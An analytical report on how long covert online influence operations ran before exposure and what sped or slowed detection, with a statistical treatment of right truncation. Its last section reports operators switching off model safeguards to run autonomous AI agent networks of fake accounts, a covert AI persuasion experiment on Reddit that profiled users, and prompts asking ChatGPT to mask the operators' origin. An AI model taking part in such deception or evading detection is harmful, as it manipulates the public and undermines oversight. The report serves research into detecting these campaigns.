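These figures are rough because the researchers measured durations in whole years. They counted each campaign as ending in the latest year for which they had evidence of activity, and they coded nothing after 2019. At least one foreign campaign and six domestic ones were still running in 2020, so they lasted longer than their recorded durations.

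How long a domestic campaign ran may be an especially poor guide to how long it went unexposed. A government that runs fake accounts against its own citizens often controls the police and courts that might otherwise stop it, so the campaign can continue after a newspaper exposes it. That could explain why domestic campaigns last longer, even if they are no better hidden.

A later version, *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (2023), extended the data to early 2021 and raised the totals to 78 foreign and 25 domestic campaigns. Even if the two added foreign campaigns had each lasted seven years, the average length of foreign campaigns would have risen only from 2.7 to 2.8 years. Later end dates for campaigns that were still running could have changed the average more.

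The first version of the database, in Martin and Shapiro's *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (2019), had 53 foreign campaigns, which lasted 2.2 years on average. The second version, a year later, had 23 more, and the average had risen by half a year. Only three of the added campaigns had started in 2019. The researchers had missed the other 20 or had lacked enough evidence to include them. Twelve of those 20 depended on information released after late June 2019, such as Facebook's takedown announcements that August and October.

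If the durations of the original 53 campaigns stayed the same, the 23 added campaigns must have lasted nearly four years on average. Some of the increase probably came from old campaigns running for another year. Either way, the 2019 average was too low, and nobody could have told by how much from the 2019 data.

### Operations that stayed hidden for longer

Some operations ran much longer than the Princeton average before anyone exposed them. The oldest in the table below is the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an organisation of anti-communist intellectuals that the CIA secretly funded during the Cold War.

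| Operation | First known activity | First public report | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | June 1950 | April 1966 | 15 years 10 months | Reporting on the CIA |
| India-linked network | 2005 | October 2019 | About 14 years | A suspicious magazine, then domain records |
| Pro-Western network | October 2017 | August 2022 | 4 years 10 months | Investigations by Twitter and Meta |
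| US campaign against Chinese vaccines | Spring 2020 | June 2024 | About 4 years | Former officials and matching accounts |

Writers and scholars founded the Congress for Cultural Freedom at a conference in West Berlin. It organised events and sponsored magazines, including *Encounter* in London. Most of its contributors believed what they wrote, and many did not know who was paying. In 1964 a congressional inquiry into tax-exempt foundations named several that had passed on CIA money, which gave journalists a lead. The New York Times reported the agency's support for the Congress on 27 April 1966. Thomas Braden, a former CIA official, confirmed it in a magazine article in May 1967.

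The India-linked network also used respectable organisations, but it stole their identities. *Indian Chronicles* (Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Srivastava Group, an Indian business, revived defunct UN-accredited organisations and used them to criticise Pakistan. One was an American body inactive since the late 1970s. Its former chairman, the law professor Louis Sohn, appeared to attend a UN meeting in 2007, although he had died the year before. Another had represented the canned-food industry. The network also included more than 750 fake media outlets covering 119 countries.

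EU DisinfoLab's researchers found the operation more or less by accident. They had read an EU publication about EP Today, a supposed magazine on European affairs that was republishing material from the Russian state broadcaster RT. They looked into the magazine and found Indian interests behind it. EU DisinfoLab published its first report on 22 October 2019 and identified 265 fake local news sites a month later.

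Investigators then used domain registrations to trace the operation back to 2005. The operators had registered more than 550 web addresses, many of them when people took less care to hide their details, and many of the registrations used the same email address. A similar network that started today could register its sites anonymously and would be harder to trace.

The delay is 14 years only if counted from the revival of the American body, and the fake news sites may be considerably younger. Paulo Casaca, a former member of the European Parliament discussed in the report, disputed some of its evidence. Machado and colleagues corrected some details but stood by their findings. The network carried on after the 2019 reports and launched EU Chronicle to replace EP Today.

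The pro-Western network came to light after Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts in July and August 2022 and shared data on them with outside researchers. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) describes fake personas and sham news outlets that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Many of the accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a sign of automation or close coordination. Outsiders might have noticed this pattern if they had known which accounts to examine. The posts also had few readers, and the average tweet received 0.49 likes.

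The delay of almost five years is measured from when one account began tweeting in October 2017, as part of a small group aimed at Afghanistan. Most of that group became active in 2019, and the operators created the Central Asian accounts between June 2020 and March 2022. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory treat the activity as a series of campaigns, not a single operation. Measured separately, the delay for the Central Asian campaign would be just over two years.

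DiResta and Perrino (2022), in *U.S. Influence Operations*, cite a Washington Post report that Facebook and Twitter had earlier contacted the Pentagon about fake accounts that they linked to the military. Infotel's *The Pentagon opens a large-scale investigation of covert psychological operations* dates those contacts to 2020, when the companies were already removing such accounts. So the platforms suspected at least part of the American activity about two years before the public learned of it. According to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*, the Pentagon ordered its commands to give a full account of their online psychological operations only after the 2022 takedowns.

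That audit did not make everything public. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) exposed a campaign that the US military ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Accounts posing as Filipinos attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. The military later spread similar messages in Central Asia and the Middle East, including the claim that Chinese vaccines might be forbidden to Muslims because they contained pork gelatin.

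Reuters interviewed more than two dozen people, including current and former officials and military contractors. It found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions. X removed them only after the reporters asked about them, around three years after the campaign had ended. X had also used IP addresses and browser data to link more than 150 other fake accounts to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia. Some of these other accounts may belong to the pro-Western network, since the regions and dates overlap.

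The vaccine campaign lasted little more than a year but took about four years to expose. Public databases of influence operations could not have included its Philippine part before June 2024, and they may still be missing other campaigns from 2020 that nobody has exposed.

### Why recorded delays look too short

Datasets leave out operations that have not yet been discovered, which makes the typical delay before exposure look shorter than it is. For example, an operation that began two years ago and will take seven years to expose would not yet appear in any dataset. Statisticians call this problem right truncation.

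To see how large the effect can be, suppose new operations start at an even rate over six years, and a researcher lists all those exposed by the end of the sixth year. Suppose also that the true delays before exposure follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. A hidden operation then has about an 18% chance of being exposed in the next year, however long it has already run.

An operation exposed after one year will be on the list if it started in the first five years, while one exposed after five years will be on it only if it started in the first year. The operation with the shorter delay is therefore five times as likely to be included.

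More generally, if the window is *W* years long, an operation with a delay of *t* years must start in the first *W* − *t* years to be included. Let *f*(*t*) be the true density of delays, which describes how common each length is. The density among the recorded cases, *g*(*t*), is then proportional to the true density multiplied by the time available:

*g*(*t*) ∝ (*W* − *t*) × *f*(*t*), for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *W*

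For delays longer than *W*, the recorded density is zero. In the example, *W* is 6 and *f*(*t*) is (1/5)e^(−*t*/5). The share of operations exposed by the end is

1 − (5/6)(1 − e^(−6/5)) ≈ 0.42

So the researcher would find about 42% of the operations. Those would have taken an average of about 1.6 years to expose, less than a third of the average for all operations. Only a little over 1% of the operations found would have taken more than five years to expose, compared with 37% of all operations.

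| Year in which operations started | Exposed by the end of year 6, per 100 | Average recorded delay |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 67 | 2.3 years |
| Year 2 | 59 | 1.9 years |
| Year 3 | 50 | 1.6 years |
| Year 4 | 39 | 1.2 years |
| Year 5 | 26 | 0.7 years |
| Year 6 | 9 | 0.3 years |
| All years | 42 | 1.6 years |

If the researcher waited another year while operations kept starting at the same rate, the average would rise to about 1.8 years, even though neither the operations nor the investigators had changed. The increase between the first two Princeton averages may have a similar cause, although those averages measure how long operations lasted.

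The five-year mean is made up, and real operations do not start at an even rate. In the Princeton data, 79% of the foreign campaigns began between 2015 and 2018. Truncation has less effect when most operations start early in the window, because investigators have longer to find them.

Truncation also distorts the number of campaigns counted for each start year. Martin and colleagues found 18 new foreign campaigns in 2017 and only three in 2019. States may have launched fewer, but in the invented example they launch the same number every year, and the number exposed still falls from 67 per 100 to nine. Nobody could have been sure in 2020 how much of the decline in Martin and colleagues' count would disappear as more campaigns were exposed.

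Statisticians can partly correct for truncation by giving more weight to the longer delays they observe. In the example, a recorded delay of five years would count five times as much as a delay of one year. Reweighting cannot show how many delays exceed the six-year window, because the dataset contains none of them. Estimating that number requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

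### Whether operations are being caught sooner

Investigators have exposed many more operations since 2017. Facebook removed more than 150 from 2017 to 2020, according to its *Threat Report on Influence Operations*. That is well above the Princeton total of 96, partly because Facebook also included operations run by companies and fringe political groups.

The delay before public exposure fell from more than five years for Secondary Infektion to about one year for Spamouflage and less than four months for Doppelganger, the most recent of the three to begin. This may suggest that operations were being caught earlier.

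But the average delays in the table above also fall steadily, from 2.3 years to 0.3, even though the investigators in the example never get faster. They fall because a recent operation can be on the list only if somebody found it quickly. Grouping operations by the year of their exposure instead makes the investigators seem to get slower, because nobody can record a delay longer than a year in the first year of the example, and longer delays appear only later.

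A fairer comparison would give every operation the same amount of time to be found. For instance, a researcher could take the operations that began in 2018 and were exposed within four years, and calculate what share were exposed in the first year. The same calculation for operations that began in 2022 would give a comparable figure. The Princeton averages cannot be used for this calculation because they measure how long operations lasted, and takedown counts do not include the time between an operation's start and its exposure.

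The pro-Western network also weakens any claim of steady improvement. Its accounts on Facebook and Instagram were active from 2017 to July 2022, so it ran in every year Facebook's review covers. By the summer of 2020 Facebook suspected the US military of running fake accounts, but the public did not learn about the network for another two years.

Facebook very probably got better at finding operations. It missed the Internet Research Agency's American accounts for years but caught most of Doppelganger's automatically. It is unclear how much sooner operations are exposed on average as a result. Doppelganger's quick exposure is weak evidence because the operation alerted newspapers by copying them.

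### Operations that nobody finds

Some operations may never be exposed, and these would not affect the average recorded delay. Suppose half of the operations in the example stayed hidden forever and the rest were exposed after the same delays as before. The researcher would find 21 of every 100 operations instead of 42, but the average recorded delay would still be 1.6 years. Without knowing how many operations states had launched, the researcher could not tell the two situations apart.

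The operations missing from the record are probably not a random sample. Twitter appears in 86% of the foreign campaigns in the Princeton database, and Martin and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect how much data Twitter and Facebook have released. An operation that stayed on less open platforms would have been more likely to escape notice. Even after the 2022 takedowns, the Central Asian part of the pro-Western network was still active on Telegram and two Russian social networks.

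Researchers also find more operations where they look more. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory noted that, with few exceptions, studies of modern operations had concentrated on authoritarian states such as Russia, China and Iran. Russia's large share of the known cases may therefore reflect how closely researchers study it as well as how many operations it runs. *IGP Releases New Dataset of Online Foreign Information Operations Targeting Elections* (Fulde-Hardy and François, 2024) presents a newer collection of operations aimed at elections, covering 2014 to 2024. These may have come to light unusually quickly, because so many people look for interference before a vote.

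Other biases make the published averages too high. Using the Princeton durations as a stand-in for delays overestimates the delay for every campaign that continued after it was exposed. Longer operations also leave more traces. They publish more posts, employ more people and give their operators more chances to make a mistake. A campaign that ran for three weeks before a local election might leave only a few deleted accounts. The database therefore probably has too few short campaigns, and the true average duration could well be less than 2.7 years.

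The typical delay is not necessarily shorter too. If nobody ever noticed the three-week campaign, its delay is still growing. The larger error in measured delays probably comes from missing slow cases, since truncation removes more operations the longer they take to expose. The size of that error is unknown, because the 1.6-year average in the example is equally consistent with every operation eventually being exposed and with half of them never being exposed.

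## What made exposure fast or slow

In the four main cases, the first public report took from a few weeks to more than five years to appear. The table below has two rows for the Internet Research Agency because its Russian and American work was exposed in very different ways.

| Operation | Start | First public report | Network identified | Operator named | First exposer | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
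| Internet Research Agency, Russian work | July 2013 | By September 2013 | March 2015, in part | September 2013 | A job applicant, then Novaya Gazeta | Visits to the office |
| Internet Research Agency, American work | April 2014 | June 2014 | September 2017 | June 2014 | BuzzFeed | Hacked emails, then advertising records |
| Secondary Infektion | January 2014 | May 2019 | June 2019 | Never | Facebook | Technical signals, then copied text |
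| Spamouflage | September 2018 | September 2019 | September 2019 | April 2023, disputed | Graphika | Twitter's data release, repeated headlines |
| Doppelganger | May 2022 | August 2022 | September 2022 | December 2022 | T-Online | Its own cloned site, then server records |

Luck explains some of the differences in how quickly operations were exposed. The rest probably depend on how many people knew about the operation, whom it imitated, how much it reused, how many people saw it, and whether anyone was looking for it.

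### How many people knew

Every employee, job applicant and contractor might talk, and the risk that someone does rises quickly with their number. Global Voices (2015) put the agency's staff at over 400. Suppose each of 400 people has an illustrative 0.5% chance of going public in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^400, or about 87%. With 30 people, it is 14%.

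The agency gave those people little reason to keep quiet. One applicant told the reporter Andrei Soshnikov that nobody upstairs read the posts, so copying text from Wikipedia was enough. According to DFRLab, the manager phoned Soshnikov soon after the visit to ask whether he belonged to the opposition, and seems to have accepted a simple "No".

A large staff is a danger to operators mainly when its members can quit, complain and talk to reporters. SC Media, citing an FBI affidavit, reported that the Chinese police's 912 group worked around the clock in shifts of four to ten officers. An apparent insider wrote of 300 people working on similar operations in one province. If both accounts describe Spamouflage, hundreds of people knew about it, yet none seems to have gone to the press. Chinese officers who leak police work risk prison, so each one's yearly chance of talking may be far below 0.5%.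 At 0.01%, a group of 300 would have about a 3% chance of a leak in any year.

### Whether it imitated someone who could investigate

An operation that impersonates somebody gives the victim a reason to expose it. Doppelganger gave at least 17 news outlets that reason by cloning their websites. Newspapers also have readers who send in suspicious links and reporters who can investigate them.

Most of the news outlets that the operation cloned did not expose it. They included the Guardian, the Daily Mail, ANSA and Der Tagesspiegel, according to ISD. RBC Ukraine warned its readers in July, but only about the fake copy of its own site. The first newsroom to find its copy and look for others did so in late August, more than three months after the operation began.

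Alaphilippe and colleagues say they began work on 30 August, the day T-Online published its article. That date is probably correct. Qurium, their technical partner, wrote less precisely that they had been investigating for three months when they published on 27 September. If Qurium's account is right, researchers were already looking at the operation within weeks of the first clones, and T-Online deserves slightly less credit than it usually gets.

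Secondary Infektion impersonated more powerful victims and still lasted for years. Its operators forged letters from American senators, and one from the head of Sweden's defence research agency, whose name they misspelled. They also forged material from Greenpeace and the Committee to Protect Journalists. Both organisations confirmed the forgeries to Nimmo and colleagues, whose investigation began only in November 2019. The victim of a forged letter can deny it, but has less to trace than the victim of a cloned website, which has a domain name, a hosting company and a server.

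### How much the operators reused

Reusing content or servers helps investigators get from one of an operation's accounts or websites to the next. Graphika used Spamouflage's repeated headlines to trace it across three platforms in a few weeks. Doppelganger's operators kept registering new web addresses, but Security Affairs reported that the new sites ran on the same physical servers as the old ones.

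Doppelganger's operators later used throwaway links to hide the route to their articles. Correctiv's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) reports that hundreds of the web domains behind those links belonged to one company, TNSecurity. It was registered in August 2023 at a London address shared with more than 5,000 other companies. The operators could buy new web addresses cheaply, but a hosting company that tolerated them was harder to replace, so they kept using the same one.

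Software can follow reused writing as well. In *Content-based features predict social media influence operations*, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) trained programs to distinguish campaigns' posts from those of ordinary Americans. They found that mass production leaves a signal strong enough to track a campaign from month to month, even when it changes accounts. But the researchers explain in TRAILS's *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?* that the method depends on knowing what earlier campaigns looked like. It should therefore work better on returning operators than on new ones.

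Reuse probably shortens the search for the rest of a network much more than the wait for the first report. The operators of the India-linked network used the same email address for many of their domain registrations, yet nobody exposed them for about 14 years. Even after the first report, finding the rest of a network can take years. Graphika identified Spamouflage in 2019, but Meta said in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) that it had tied the activity on more than 50 apps together "for the first time".

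### How many people saw it

A large audience should bring exposure sooner, because more people can notice something odd. Nimmo argues that stories that spread among real users on several platforms tend to attract technology journalists. An operation with few readers can avoid that attention. Iran's early attempts to influence the 2012 Republican primaries and the 2014 Scottish independence referendum got little response even from the communities they targeted. Graphika published its report on them in May 2020, about eight years after the first attempt.

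Operators have to choose between reaching people and staying hidden. *Old Meets New in Online Influence* (Goldstein, 2024) describes an Indian network that showed its posts only to accounts it had befriended, and an Iranian one that linked to websites people could open only with the Tor browser. Both precautions kept out most potential readers.

Posts often attract attention without anyone exposing the people behind them. In January 2017 the Los Angeles Times embedded tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in an article about Starbucks and refugees. British tabloids quoted another of the agency's accounts after a terrorist attack in London that March.

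An operation could draw press coverage without being exposed. In May 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency secretly organised both an anti-Muslim protest in Houston and the counter-protest. A Houston journalist wrote about the planned protest ten days beforehand and quoted its Facebook invitation, which encouraged people to bring firearms. The journalist had good reason to look into the organisers but no reason to suspect that they were in St Petersburg, and the Russian role did not become public until November 2017, about 18 months later.

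Graphika found Spamouflage after about a year, even though hardly anyone watched its videos. A large audience seems to help expose an operation only if some of the people in it suspect a hidden operator, and investigators with good data can find an operation that has no large audience.

### Whether anyone was searching

In April 2017 Facebook published a white paper on organised attempts to misuse its platform, but it did not find the agency's American accounts until it reviewed advertising purchases in response to questions about Russian interference. Its chief security officer at the time reported that the accounts had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017, so the agency was still buying ads a month after the white paper came out (Stamos, 2017).

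Exposure can also happen when nobody is searching. Natalya Lvova, who first described the agency's work in public, was looking for a job.

### How little four cases can prove

Four operations are too few to determine how much each of these five factors matters. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and four operations cover at most four of them. A formula with a weight for each factor and a baseline delay would have six unknowns, so many different sets of weights would fit the four delays equally well.

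The factors also overlap. Doppelganger was the only one of the four to clone newspapers, and it started last, when the most investigators were working. If it had started in 2014, T-Online might have found the copy of its site just as fast, but far fewer specialists would have been available to take the investigation further.

Comparing a single operation at different times is somewhat more informative. For years, nobody connected Secondary Infektion's posts. DFRLab then did so within about seven weeks of Facebook's announcement. The old posts had not changed, but researchers now had a lead and a reason to follow it. This comparison makes active searching the best supported of the five explanations, though it is only one case and the lead came from data that outsiders could not see.

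### More investigators after 2017

The number of people searching for covert operations grew quickly after Facebook's discovery. Facebook began regularly removing operations and reporting on them, and in October 2018 Twitter began publishing the posts of accounts it linked to states. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* counts 23 operations in Twitter's releases, with 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets.

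Outsiders could use the archives to find campaigns that nobody had reported at the time. Twitter released its August 2019 data because of the Hong Kong protests, but *Tweeting through the Great Firewall* (2019), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also described earlier campaigns against the publisher Gui Minhai, the lawyer Yu Wensheng and protesting Chinese army veterans. Twitter had also tipped off Facebook, which then found related accounts on its own platform.

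The new field depended on a few companies and donors. In *Survey on Countering Influence Operations Highlights Steep Challenges, Great Opportunities*, Smith and Thompson (2020) received answers from 53 people working to counter influence operations. Of these, 59% ranked poor access to company or government data as the biggest or second-biggest obstacle, and almost 40% ranked funding that high. Some leading researchers feared that donors would lose interest if Donald Trump lost the 2020 election. One thought funders preferred dramatic claims to long investigations with no guaranteed result. Graphika needed that kind of investigation to reconstruct Secondary Infektion.

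### What closed between 2023 and 2025

Much of this capacity then disappeared in less than three years, including several resources that had helped expose operations described earlier.

| Date | What changed | What it had contributed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Twitter replaced free research access with paid plans | Open-data maps of account networks |
| June 2024 | News broke that Stanford was winding down its Internet Observatory | Analysis of the pro-Western network |
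| 14 August 2024 | Meta closed CrowdTangle | Tracing of Doppelganger's Facebook posts |
| 5 February 2025 | The US attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Warnings to platforms about foreign operations |
| 16 April 2025 | The State Department closed its office on foreign information manipulation | Public reports on foreign propaganda |
| 20 August 2025 | The US director of national intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordination of intelligence on election interference |

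Until March 2023, Twitter let approved academics download up to ten million tweets a month for free. After that, $100 a month bought access to 10,000 tweets, and large-scale access reportedly started at $42,000 a month, so a student could no longer afford to map a suspicious network out of curiosity. Twitter also stopped releasing data on state-linked accounts after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

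CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how they spread. Alaphilippe and colleagues used it to investigate Doppelganger. Meta replaced it with the Meta Content Library, but users must apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms do not qualify. This restriction matters because newspapers were the first to report two of the four main operations.

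The Stanford Internet Observatory, which Stamos founded in 2019, faced lawsuits and a Republican-led congressional investigation over its work on election rumours. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre and said some of the work would continue. But Stamos had already stepped down as director, and DiResta, its research manager, left in 2024.

Trump administration officials defended the government closures as protecting free speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the State Department office and its predecessor of working to silence Americans. Critics replied that the closures would make it easier for foreign governments to interfere unnoticed.

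Closing the government offices may delay official confirmation of operations more than their discovery. Journalists, a platform or a research company first exposed each of the four operations in the comparison table, and governments mostly added names and evidence later. But government leads have also helped platforms investigate, which is easy to overlook because the platform usually makes the announcement. An FBI tip led Facebook to the Peace Data accounts, and law-enforcement indicators helped Reddit investigate the leaked trade papers.

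### What has grown

Europe, by contrast, has expanded government monitoring of influence operations and researchers' access to platform data. France created VIGINUM, its agency for detecting foreign online interference, in 2021, two years before the French government confirmed who ran Doppelganger. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms since 29 October 2025. They apply through a national regulator and must explain how the data will help them study a serious risk to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

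The new rules are probably more useful for studying a known operation than for finding an unknown one. Graphika, for example, would have struggled to specify in advance the data that led it to Spamouflage.

AI companies have become a source of leads. OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024 and has published more since. It can see operators drafting material before it appears on social media, but only if they use its products.

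Many investigators were still working in 2026. Meta continued to publish threat reports, and Graphika and Alethea both exposed activity aimed at the American midterms shortly before the vote.

### Whether delays are getting longer

Meta appears to be sharing less information with outside researchers, which is the best evidence that delays in exposure may be growing. It used to give DFRLab, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory information about networks before removing them. Goldstein judged that this sharing had slowed by December 2024 because outside researchers were publishing fewer reports on the removals. He also expects operators to move to platforms that enforce their rules less strictly, where they can take fewer precautions.

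Recent cases do not clearly show whether exposure is getting faster or slower. Alethea exposed Doppelganger's October 2026 wave within weeks of its first posts, but the operation was already well known and was still imitating newspapers. Graphika's report that month included a Spamouflage account that had been posting about American politics for 16 months.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the typical delay has changed. Even a comparison that gave older and newer operations the same two years to be found could miss a serious decline in detection. If investigators now overlook operations that they would once have found after 18 months, those cases would drop out of the newer group and its average delay could fall.

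The losses probably matter most for exposing new operators. Investigators can still compare a suspicious account with years of material from Doppelganger or Spamouflage. They have much less evidence to use against a group with no history that posts mainly on X or Telegram, and fewer outside researchers can now afford to investigate.

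## Campaigns run with AI, and how they came to light

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on Reddit. The forum's moderators found out only because the researchers told them. Since then, AI companies, Meta and The New York Times have exposed several political campaigns that relied on AI, some more than a year after they began. People still did much of the work in most of these campaigns. Some of the best evidence came from operators who had used a chatbot to write reports for their superiors.

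### The Zurich test on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view changes, even slightly, can award a "delta" to the commenter who changed it. The Zurich researchers used these awards to measure how persuasive AI could be in a real discussion. They ran 34 accounts, which posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

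The accounts had invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second AI system first read the other person's posting history and guessed their age, sex and politics, so the reply could appeal to them.

Reddit's spam filters restricted 21 of the accounts, but nobody recognised them as part of one project. The researchers wrote to the moderators after finishing the project, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April 2025. Many members were angry that nobody had asked for their consent, and the researchers decided not to publish their paper.

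The test therefore has no true delay to exposure. It shows only that the accounts could run for about four months without anyone exposing them. If the forum had a 20% chance of exposing the test in any given month, the test would still have lasted four months about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If the chance were 50% a month, that figure would fall to about 6%. The result is fairly good evidence that the forum was not quick to spot AI accounts, but it can't distinguish a typical delay of six months from one of six years.

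It also comes from a single forum, whose members expect strangers to argue with them. The researchers checked each comment before posting it, so they could have held back any that would have exposed the accounts. The figures come from an unpublished draft. Even so, few covert campaigns leave any count of how many people changed their minds. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion at all.

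### The agent-run networks of 2026

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported on campaigns that were much closer to full automation. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, wrote that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents from Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. Agents are programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. Hundreds of them reportedly opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this.

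These claims came from security researchers and from US officials who spoke anonymously. According to a republished version of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the campaigns were crude but caught the attention of US intelligence, technology companies and security experts. They traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to the two states and the Israeli ones to two private companies. It is not clear how any of the campaigns were first detected.

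The Iranian campaign is the easiest to check, because Meta had almost certainly described it three weeks earlier. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) first reported the news on 27 August, the day Meta published its threat report. Meta had removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, and the Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego, shared anti-Republican memes, and tagged real journalists and politicians. The Times described the same behaviour and "nearly 80,000" followers.

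The officials described AI agents that handled every stage of a campaign, while Meta said only that AI had made some of the content. A few people could easily run 35 accounts by hand. Meta may not have been able to tell what software was controlling them, or the officials may have been counting other accounts on TikTok and X. Until somebody publishes technical evidence, it is safer to say only that the campaign used AI and may have run largely on its own.

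The start date is also vague. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026, at least eight weeks before Meta's report. Meta found them through an internal investigation, even though the operators had connected only through American and Canadian internet addresses.

IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, ran one of the Israeli campaigns. Over the summer its AI agents commented on Israel's coming election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. A US official said the agents had created thousands of accounts. But IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). If so, people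 obtained the accounts in the ordinary way before the agents took them over.

Sellek called the project defensive research and said the comments did little to boost engagement. Posting on both sides of an election is consistent with that explanation, but also with a campaign meant to stir up arguments. Like the Zurich test, the project was hidden from the people who read the comments.

Meta's report also covers a larger Israeli influence-for-hire network, which could be the other campaign in the Times article. It had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and about 248,000 accounts followed those on Instagram. The operators set up pages that posed as local news sources, religious groups and activists, then used automated accounts connected to a commercial AI service to write comments that made the pages look popular. They called this method "Mother-Child".

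Meta gave no start date, but the network used some of its accounts to target New York City's mayoral campaign, which ended on 4 November 2025, so it must have been active more than nine months before Meta's report.

Very little is public about the Chinese agent-run campaign, including when it began and how many people it reached.

Every covert network that Meta described in August used generative AI in some way, if only for profile pictures. Meta says it still found them from their behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. For example, operators in Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write original articles for their fake news sites, but some of their social media accounts posted identical messages in quick succession. Meta concluded that its detection methods still work against networks that use AI, but it cannot say how many others it missed.

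### A think tank made of borrowed names

AI companies can instead start their investigations from the operators' prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how some AI-generated social media posts led investigators to the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia, and its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

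The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts and comments promoting the institute. They wrote their prompts in Russian and told the chatbot to hide any linguistic signs of where they came from. ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. An article about Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition" instead of the "traffic light coalition", apparently because somebody had run a Slavic text through a translation program that left "svetofor" untranslated.

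OpenAI also connected the institute to a dozen Telegram channels, which it might never have done without one operator's prompts. The operator had made logos for the channels and kept asking ChatGPT for Russian summaries of what they were doing. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts.

OpenAI published its findings on 25 August 2026, about 18 months after the operators registered the website in February 2025. The delay would be about 11 months if counted from the oldest article in OpenAI's sample, which was dated September 2025.

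The institute used the names of many people who could have exposed it. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, described this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The site listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. An obscure website may never reach anyone who knows the people it lists. Doppelganger's cloned newspapers had been easier to notice because the operators promoted them to the same public that read the real ones.

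The site was still publishing when Brandt's article appeared on 3 September.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

On 8 October 2026, six weeks after the Burke report, OpenAI exposed two more operations, which it called "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". In both, the operators hid behind people or organisations that appeared to be independent.

Dark Clark was a Russian operation in Latin America. Its operators used an invented person, "Mia Clark", to run the Social Research Center, which supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, reports that the operators hired real researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The CIA had used the Congress for Cultural Freedom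 in a similar way.

In May 2026, according to their own reports, the operators also posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. Some schools reportedly sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them.

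According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to produce campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) mentions exceptions such as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials.

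OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5 on a six-point scale that measures how far operations spread, higher than any other operation it had disrupted. People hired the researchers and wrote most of the articles, so the ranking has little to do with the AI.

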